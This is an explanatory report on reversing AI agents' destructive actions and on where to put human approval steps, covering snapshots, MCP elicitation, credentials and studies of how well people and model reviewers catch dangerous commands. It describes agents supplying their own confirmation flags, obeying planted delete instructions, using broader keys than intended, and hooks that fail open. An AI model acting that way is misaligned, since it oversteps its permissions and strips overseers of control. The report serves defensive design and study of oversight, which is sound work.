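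| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, work kept | Agent's edit removed, work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, work kept | Nothing undone, work kept |

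A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and reverts only the agent's changes. If later edits overlap with those changes, it leaves the file for a person to resolve.

A database can lose later work while appearing perfectly restored. Waghmare and Sufi showed this with SQLite, a small database program:

1. At the start, the database doesn't contain the table that the agent is about to create.
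2. The agent creates the table.
3. Someone else adds a row to it.
4. The agent undoes its own action by dropping the table.

Dropping the table has returned the database to its starting state, so a check against a snapshot from step 1 would pass even though the new row is gone. When a safeguard blocked the drop because of that row, the row survived. Creating an empty table is only R2, but dropping one that holds someone's data can be R4, so an undo needs its own grade when it runs.

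Changed rows call for similar care. The database tool in the tests made each update final immediately, so a later `ROLLBACK`, the standard command for cancelling unfinished changes, had nothing to cancel. Writing the old value back worked if the command first checked that nobody had touched the row. For example, if an agent has changed order 7 from "open" to "closed", this would reverse it:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'open' WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'closed'`

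If a colleague has since marked the order "refunded", the command matches no rows and changes nothing. The command would still wrongly change the order if the colleague had reviewed it and decided that "closed" was correct. A version number on each row would prevent that.

The usual way to undo a Git commit is a soft reset, but this loses the markers of a pending merge, so the next commit does not record that the two branches were joined. A soft reset can also undo the wrong commit. If a colleague commits after the agent, going back one step removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place.

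Whether an action could be undone also depended on the browser. Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so their results don't show how often undo fails in practice. They also didn't test writes made at the same moment as an undo, which are common in production and could invalidate a check that had just passed. Rolling a shop's whole database back by an hour discards every order from that hour, including the ones the agent never touched. Snapshots are therefore best for workspaces that only the agent uses. For live data, delayed deletion and checked reversals are usually better because they leave other people's changes alone.

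### What no snapshot covers

Restoring a mail server doesn't remove a sent message from the recipient's inbox. A team can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the agent or a person can cancel them. Like soft deletion, this keeps the action reversible until the message leaves.

Payments are harder to reverse, because restoring old records can make things worse. If an agent pays a supplier and someone then restores the database to an hour before the payment, the supplier still has the money but the record of the payment is gone, so the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that addresses this kind of problem by recording irreversible effects and using that record to limit what a restored agent may retry.

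Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Replacing a stolen password stops the thief from using it again but doesn't recover whatever the thief has already copied, so secrets have to be protected before a program reads them. YoloFS can pause when a program tries to open a protected file and ask the user about that file. Patil and colleagues suggest giving the model a dummy key instead of the real one, so it has no secret to reveal.

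A snapshot also cannot undo downtime, as PocketOS's customers found. Restoring a large database can take hours even from a perfect backup, so a team should time a full restore before it lowers any action's destructiveness class because a backup exists.

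## Placing the approval step where the agent cannot skip it

Even good backups cannot reverse some actions, so a person has to be able to stop those actions beforehand. An organisation can put the approval rule in the agent's instructions, in the host application that runs the agent, in the tool server that carries out the call, or in the credentials and cloud platform behind the server. A rule further from the model is harder for the model to skip, but the software applying it usually has less information about what the user wanted.

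| Place for the rule | What it enforces | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Nothing, though they make the agent more likely to ask | The agent overlooks them or misjudges the action |
| Host application | It can hold any call that passes through it | Approval is off, or the action takes another route |
| Tool server | It can refuse any call to its own tools | The host can't show the server's question, and the server acts anyway |
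| Credentials and cloud platform | Nobody can act without a key that allows the action | The key allows more than its owner thinks, or the agent finds another key |

### Instructions that ask for confirmation

Bui published OpenDev's full prompt. Its "Action Safety" section lets the agent freely take local, reversible actions such as editing files, but tells it to check with the user before deleting files or branches, dropping database tables, force-pushing, sending messages or changing shared permissions. Approval in one context doesn't carry over to others, and the agent may skip confirmation if the user explicitly asks it to work more autonomously.

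This is a sensible policy, but it is only text that the model reads, so it can't stop an agent from dropping a table without asking. It also leaves the agent to decide whether an action is destructive, and an agent that has mistaken the live database for a disposable copy may see no reason to ask. Instructions lose influence as a session gets longer, which Bui calls "instruction fade-out". OpenDev tries to counter this by repeating the relevant guidance just before a decision.

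OpenDev can enforce approval with separate code. In manual mode, this code holds every tool call until the user allows it. A team can also add a hook, a script that runs before each call and can block it regardless of the prompt or approval setting. In automatic mode, OpenDev approves every call except those that match a built-in list of dangerous patterns such as `rm -rf /`. If a destructive call matches none of those patterns and the team has no hook for it, the prompt may be the only safeguard.

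Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Claude Code documentation. Instructions influence what the model tries to do, but the host program enforces the permission rules.

### Approval in the host

A host usually blocks calls on a list of forbidden actions, allows those on a list of low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this an "Approval Gate".

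Codex combines this with a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default write only in the current project and can't use the network, and it must ask before going beyond either limit. It also asks before calling any MCP tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

The user can turn all of this off. One Codex option stops the approval prompts, and another, nicknamed `--yolo`, removes the sandbox as well.

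A host's rules may also cover only one route to the data. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code notes that a control on the built-in file tools doesn't automatically cover programs the agent starts from the shell, such as a Python script.

A safety hook that crashes can let an action through, and this failure is easy to miss. In Claude Code, a hook blocks a call by ending with exit code 2. After any other error code, execution continues, according to Anthropic's documentation from 2025. Newer versions have a setting that blocks the action when the hook fails, but the default on most events is still to proceed, according to the third-party guide claude.nagdy.me.

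### Approval in the tool server

An MCP server can send the user a question through a feature called elicitation. If an agent calls a tool that drops a database, for example, the server can return a question instead of a result. The host shows the question to the user, then repeats the call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lists three possible answers: accept, decline, and cancel (the user closed the question without choosing).

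Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol server had to hold a connection open while it waited for a user's response, which was awkward for large services. The current version of the protocol removes that requirement. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said the change would let the company's tools get confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

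Elicitation only works if the host can show the question. If it can't, the server may act without an answer ("fail open") or refuse to act ("fail closed"). The standard doesn't specify which. Yao and colleagues found a Kubernetes server whose confirmation rules fail open by default. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS left confirmation off by default, reasoning that hosts already handle it.

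Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose drop-database tool asks the user for confirmation through MCP elicitation but proceeds if that step fails. By default, four well-known hosts, including the coding tool Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK, neither show elicitation requests nor ask for approval before MCP calls. On any of these hosts, a call to this tool deletes the database without anyone's approval.

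A host that supports elicitation could also answer the question itself, and the server would receive "accept" with no proof that a person chose it. The example client in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python developers, accepts every question automatically to keep the code short. A server can instead direct the user to its own web page, outside the host. In that mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must check separately what they did there.

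### Approval through credentials

If an agent's key doesn't permit deletions, the cloud platform can reject them regardless of what the agent, the host or the tool server does. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers recommend this kind of control for anything that needs a guarantee.

The platform typically just allows or rejects a request. It has no access to what the user asked for, and it can't tell an agent's mistake from an administrator's decision if both use the same key. An organisation that wants a person to decide therefore needs two credentials, much as in Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design. The agent gets a key that can't delete anything, and only the gateway can use the stronger key, after approval.

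This arrangement fails if the agent can find a key with broader permissions, as an agent did at PocketOS. Codex's cloud version reduces that risk by making secrets available during setup and removing them before the agent starts.

### How often anyone confirms a destructive call

Yao and colleagues measured how the server and the host work together in practice. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry: the 200 most popular, and 800 picked at random from about 17,000 others. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, and two AI models then read the code of 366 of them. The researchers sorted the destructive ones into five tiers by what happens under default settings:

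| Tier | What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can show the question, and otherwise acts (fails open) | 0.2% |
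| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered (fails closed) | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, found that their program had missed 83% of the destructive ones, and corrected the estimates for this.

The tier labels look reliable. The two models agreed on 95% of them, and two human annotators reached the same tier for 58 of 60 tools. The models labeled somewhat too many tools as destructive. Correcting for this would remove the label from about 12% of the tools that have it, mostly ones with reversible effects such as renaming a project.

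Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. The researchers found 168 tools that use it by default before a destructive action, but 130 of these still run if the host can't show the question. Of these, 30 go ahead without confirmation and 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can supply.

Yao and colleagues then traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 popular open-source hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. Seven hosts prompt the user, Codex decides from the tool's labels, and one host, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to a model. The other 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 SDKs. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option or a hook, but the programmer has to set it up.

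The researchers paired each of 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, the call would run with no approval. The host would prompt for approval in 31.9%, and the server would reach a person in 2.9%.

The 60.7% gives a little-used application as much weight as a popular one and assumes default settings, which users can change, so it doesn't measure the share of destructive calls that run unapproved in real use. It also depends heavily on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source ones, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%. The finding that servers rarely make up for a host that doesn't prompt for approval is more reliable, because it comes from the servers' own code.

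### Why a flag that the model sets is not approval

A T2 tool might require a setting called `confirm` to be "true" before it deletes anything, presumably so that the model will check with the user first. But the model fills in the settings of every call it makes, so it can request the deletion and confirm it without asking anyone.

Yao and colleagues tested this with a harmless server that held a list of notes in memory. When a user asked for one note to be deleted, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user. The user wanted the note deleted, so this did no harm, but a model that had picked the wrong note could have set the flag just as easily.

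In another test, the list of notes contained planted text telling the agent to delete a second note. Four of the five low-cost models obeyed in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth, DeepSeek, never did. On the server whose only check was a label, all 180 deletion attempts succeeded. Where the server required the flag and the planted text didn't mention it, the models set it anyway and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. Stronger models may attempt such deletions less often, but they can also set the flag.

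The flag stopped about a quarter of those attempts, and a required preview may give a model the chance to detect its own mistake, but neither gives a person control over whether the action runs.

### What would close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen under three defaults. The last column of the table covers tools that their program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, and gives the share of pairs in which the user would still have to answer a question. All figures are for the 25 applications.

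| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs that interrupt the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label marks it read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

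Supporting elicitation on every host would change little because so few servers ask the user a question. Prompting by default works much better because it also covers tools whose authors did nothing. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. Counting the destructive tools that the program failed to flag raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

This causes many more pointless prompts, which add to approval fatigue. Many would appear only because a harmless tool has no label, so server authors could reduce them by labelling those tools. A host should still skip the prompt only for servers it trusts.

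If every destructive tool failed closed, none would run without approval, but most of these tools would stop working in most applications. In 14.4% of pairs across all hosts, the server would needlessly refuse a call that the user would approve in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, though the server would still have to trust that declaration.

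The practical course for an organisation choosing now is to turn on approval in its own host and keep deletion rights out of the agent's credentials, since it can do both without relying on the developers of thousands of servers.

### What a valid approval contains

An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent couldn't have produced the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes this test, and many common designs fail it. If the agent asks "shall I continue?" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. A notification on the user's phone is harder to fake, but if the agent wrote its text, the user is approving the agent's description rather than the action.

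Kodathala and colleagues use European payment rules as a model for tying each approval to one exact action. When a customer approves an online payment, the approval code must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. In four of the eight agent runtimes that the researchers could check, the action could still change after somebody had approved it.

A sound procedure has six steps:

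1. **Hold the call.** A gateway or host outside the agent's control stores the exact tool, arguments and account.
2. **Look up the facts.** Ordinary code, not the agent, finds the target, the environment, the quantity affected and the way to recover.
3. **Ask a person** through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer on.
4. **Tie the answer to the stored call**, with a short expiry and a single use.
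5. **Check the facts again, then run the stored call** with a credential that the agent never holds.
6. **Refuse in every other case**, including when the person declines, nobody answers or part of the system breaks.

The request for step 3 might look like this for an invented car rental company:

| Line | What the approver sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete bookings whose status is "cancelled" | The stored call |
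| Environment | Production | The account that would run the call |
| Quantity | 4,112 of 61,870 bookings | A count made just before asking |
| Recovery | Backup from 2 a.m.; three hours to restore; later changes lost | The backup system |
| Agent's reason (unchecked) | "Clearing out test data" | The agent |

The agent's reason contradicts the environment and the quantity, so the approver has grounds to refuse. If the agent had written the whole request, the request might have contained only the last line.

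MCP's Python toolkit handles much of step 4. It ties each answer to the tool, a fingerprint of its arguments and the exact question, and to the user if the server knows who that is. The answer expires after ten minutes by default. But Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) warns that these measures don't stop someone from using an answer twice before it expires. The server has to keep its own record of used approvals.

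Step 5 repeats the check because matching the arguments isn't always enough. Suppose the approver agrees to delete 40 cancelled bookings, and five minutes later a faulty import marks thousands more as cancelled. The approval still matches the unchanged command, but the command would now delete thousands of bookings. The gateway can run the deletion as a database transaction and roll it back if the count exceeds what the approver saw. For a command such as `make migrate`, the fingerprint should also cover the script that the command runs.

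Approving each call separately is tedious when an agent makes many similar ones. Kodathala and colleagues allow one approval to cover several calls, as long as it fixes every argument except those the approver deliberately leaves open within a limit. This excludes a blanket approval such as "always allow deletions," but an engineer could let an agent delete up to 20 preview databases from one named project before 6 p.m.

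An approver who reviews calls one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. The paper's system sharply reduced unsafe effects when it was used to block actions.

Approving actions on a separate phone may not be worth the trouble for everyone. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, it had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own machine, though the experiments used simulated approvers and language models, not people. A phone still helps if an attacker controls the whole machine.

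### Testing that the step works

A team can copy Yao and colleagues' method by building a tool that deletes only a disposable test item, then reading the result from the tool server's log, because the agent's own report isn't good enough for the reasons given earlier. In the researchers' own test, five of the hosts deleted a note without asking for approval, although the tool was labeled destructive. Codex and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog before any call reached the server.

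It is best to test the approval step by sending the destructive call directly to the gateway as well as through the agent. A cautious model can hide a missing approval step because it never attempts the deletion. With the planted text, DeepSeek made no unwanted deletions on the same unprotected setups where other models deleted the note every time they tried.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Approve the call normally | The item disappears, and the log records who approved it |
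| Decline, close the prompt, or leave it unanswered | The item is still there |
| Run the agent with nobody present, or in a host that can't show questions | The call fails |
| Approve one deletion, then use that approval for a different item | The call fails |
| Use an approval twice, after it expires, or from another user's account | The call fails |
| Attempt the same deletion from the shell and from a script | The same approval step appears, or the call fails |
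| Make the approval hook crash | The call fails |
| Send the deletion straight to the cloud platform with the agent's own key | The platform rejects it |

Some of these results depend on which toolkit the developers used. MCP's Python toolkit protects the record of an unfinished approval against tampering by default in its standard server. According to Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, MCP's TypeScript toolkit does so only if the developer turns the protection on.

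The team should repeat the tests after every update, using the version it actually runs. Yao and colleagues found support for elicitation in the source code of one host, opencode, but the release they installed did not support it.

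## Whether people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

Even when an agent can't skip an approval step, the step works only if the person approving catches dangerous actions. In the largest experiment so far, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In a smaller experiment, they stopped more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anyone writing an approval rule needs to know whether their approvers will be more like the first group or the second.

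### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before it changed Claude Code's default to auto mode, which uses a model reviewer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

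The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the model blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that the model allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
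| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People therefore caught six of the model's 116 misses, or about 5%. With so few catches, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 11%. Even 11% is lower than the 15% they caught among the commands the model also blocked, which suggests that people and the model tended to miss the same commands. Having a person review the commands the model allowed would have raised the share blocked in this test from 89.0% to 89.6%.

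Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later results, which could explain part of the drop.

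The testers had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompt than an engineer who would have to restore the database. But people who know that someone is watching may take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people improve after a mistake. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands people or the model blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The company had an interest in the result too, since it was about to replace most prompts with the model.

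### How people treat ordinary prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so many everyday approvals are probably reflexive.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts work. People evidently do push back when they get something readable at a natural pause. But many of those rejections probably reflect taste, such as wanting a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful actions.

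Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that disables them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is close to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files as easily as the shell can.

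Developers' own accounts fit this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

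Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not be any more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

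The survey also gives some reason to doubt that higher stakes would have made Anthropic's testers much more careful. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop an essential operation, reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. All of these results are self-reported.

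### An experiment in which people did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions: 11 that were needed to do what the user had asked, and seven that were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

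Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Method | How it worked | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval (34 people) | The person decided on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Automated review (44 people) | A model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules (35 people) | The person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

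After statistical adjustment, per-action approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the standing rules, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. Only the 20.1-point gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger in the original randomised sample.

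The standing rules failed mainly because they rarely settled anything in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan's data don't show why they approved more than the other groups did. They still felt in control, no less than the other groups did.

The name "automated review" is slightly misleading, because the model in this experiment could only allow an action or refer it to a person. It referred all seven overreach actions, so people in that group faced the same seven decisions as people asked to approve every action. They saw fewer routine requests in between, which cut the day's prompts from 18 to 10, but this had no visible benefit.

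Some approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in the per-action group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

The action most similar to those the approval rule covers was to "permanently delete an old work timesheet", which nobody had asked for. Of the 78 people in the per-action and automated-review groups, 28 (36%) approved it, even though the prompt named the record and stated that the deletion was permanent.

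### Fatigue and the number of requests

Yan's per-action group blocked about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked about 14% of dangerous commands. The gap may come from their different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", so reviewing requests was their whole task, while each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers during other work. Expertise can't explain the gap, since the testers were professionals and Yan's participants were not.

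Anthropic's testers also faced many more prompts, but fatigue explains only part of the gap. Even early in a session, they blocked only 17%, compared with 60% in Yan's experiment.

Fatigue can still matter a great deal where people start out attentive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, represents a reviewer's reliability, the chance that they stop a dangerous action put in front of them, with this formula:

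r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention slips. Up to that point they catch everything, so r is 1. Each further request lowers r by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer at their 45th request is 20 over, so r is 0.6. At the 65th request they are 40 over, and r reaches its minimum of 0.2.

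Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, with ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A person who reviews all 100 catches about 56% of the dangerous ones on average, so between four and five get through. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only the 25 riskiest-looking actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stays fresh and stops all eight. Only the two that the filter missed get through, less than half as many as before.

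The filter has to be reasonably good for this to work. If it picked out only five of the ten dangerous actions, the other five would run without review, and asking for approval of every action would be slightly better.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. At the best setting, 64% of the actions went to the reviewer and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. If the system sends about 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

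These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the shape of the curve rather than measuring it in people, and the conclusion that asking too often does harm follows directly from that assumption. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect. In the example above, people who performed like Anthropic's testers would stop between 0.5 and 1.7 of the ten dangerous actions when reviewing all 100, and about 1.4 when reviewing only the selected 25. Asking less often barely helps if people don't read requests properly even when fresh.

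### When dangerous requests are rare

Seven of Yan's 18 actions (39%) were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The difference matters because people are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

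Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the 10% figure in advance.

Majority votes did not help, because when each person is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong even more often. The same problem affects approval by several people. If three reviewers judge independently and each stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority vote stops about 5%, while allowing any one of them to refuse stops about 35%. Three engineers who read the same misleading prompt probably won't judge independently.

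Because of the prevalence effect, approvers become more likely to miss bad requests as agents improve and make fewer of them. Practice might counter this. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed in images with known answers and told people afterwards whether they had been right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these practice images showed cancer than when a fifth did. A company could similarly send its approvers test requests that look dangerous but do no harm if approved.

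Inserting test cases may not help reviewers much in catching dangerous actions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen every image.

### What the request tells the approver

Yan's prompts described what each action would do, for example "Read your recent bank transactions", and put the technical tool name behind a "more info" button. A coding agent usually shows the command itself, so the person has to work out what it would do.

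In their survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that products offer the most informative displays, such as plans and lists of changes, for the rarest kinds of approval. The most frequent prompts mostly show raw commands. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject plans so much more often than single actions.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that missing or inadequate user review was part of the cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision (a few reports involved both).

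One such prompt was for approval to run `python3 setup.py`, which, like `make clean`, runs whatever is in the file. In another, a user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense line of shell code with a file check, an edit and a search. It also included an option to allow `sed -i`, which edits files in place, without asking again. A user who chose that option to get past one confusing prompt would not have been asked to approve later `sed -i` edits.

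Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything, so the 80 cases and the 31 may share a cause. The counts can't show how often prompts fail in general, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. The user's review was a factor in fewer reports than the model's own errors (168) or weak safeguards in the agent's software (218).

Better information seems to go with better decisions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review. This may be because careful developers tend both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt also make clear whether the action can be reversed. Neither they nor Yan tested the same dangerous request with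 and without a plain description, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Rare approvals for production changes

If applied strictly, the approval rule would produce requests unlike those in either experiment. An engineer might get a few a week, each with a plain description of what would be lost, and would be held responsible if the system failed. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested these conditions directly.

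The nearest comparison is hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital where the software sorted warnings by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where it didn't. The software may have prevented clinicians from overriding the most severe warnings, which would explain the 100% rate, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of sorting alone.

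Labeling a warning as severe doesn't ensure that people heed it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 warnings that one hospital's software had classed as very severe. Many were false alarms, and a single pair of drug types caused about half. If every routine deployment triggers a red "irreversible production action" prompt, engineers will learn to click through it too.

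Making requests rare also has a drawback. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply an old observation about automation, that people who seldom have to step in lose the skill and awareness they need when they do. An engineer who gets one request on a Thursday afternoon may not know what the agent has been doing since Monday. They suggest deliberate pauses before approval, rotating approvers, and keeping up approvers' practical skills. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test these measures on agent approvals.

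Even people with few decisions to make and plenty of time miss many faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a hidden fault but passed the basic automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on the others. An approval that takes ten seconds therefore deserves more suspicion than one from an engineer who sounds unsure.

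A visible failure made participants more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. This suggests that caution after a bad incident may fade quickly, though the numbers are small.

Together, these results suggest that rare, well-described production approvals would stop considerably more than 14% of bad requests. Yan's 60% is the most relevant figure, but it is probably optimistic because so many of the requests in that experiment were bad. An organisation could reasonably guess that its approvers would stop about half, but it shouldn't rely on approval alone to protect data it can't replace. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is sensible because a few reviews a week take little time, but its own experiment gives no reason to think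 such reviews are reliable.

A company can test its own approvers by occasionally sending a harmless request that looks realistically dangerous through the normal channel and counting the refusals. Getting a precise figure would take a long time. If approvers refused 12 of 20 test requests, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That result would still show that they were doing better than Anthropic's testers.

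## Letting a model approve actions in place of a person

A model's attention doesn't fade after 50 requests, and in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the model reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic had chosen as clearly dangerous. Model reviewers are much less reliable at judging whether an agent has gone too far when the answer depends on what the user meant, as it often does.

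Two widely used coding agents now offer a model reviewer. Claude Code has auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review. The two features differ in which actions they review and in what information the reviewer receives.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic published the original design on March 25, 2026. Each action that the agent proposes goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

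1. Claude Code applies its fixed rules and the user's own. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once, and so do commands that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
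3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it answers. This second answer decides.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic hid the prose so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved a deletion. When Anthropic included the prose and the results, the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it caught more of these actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

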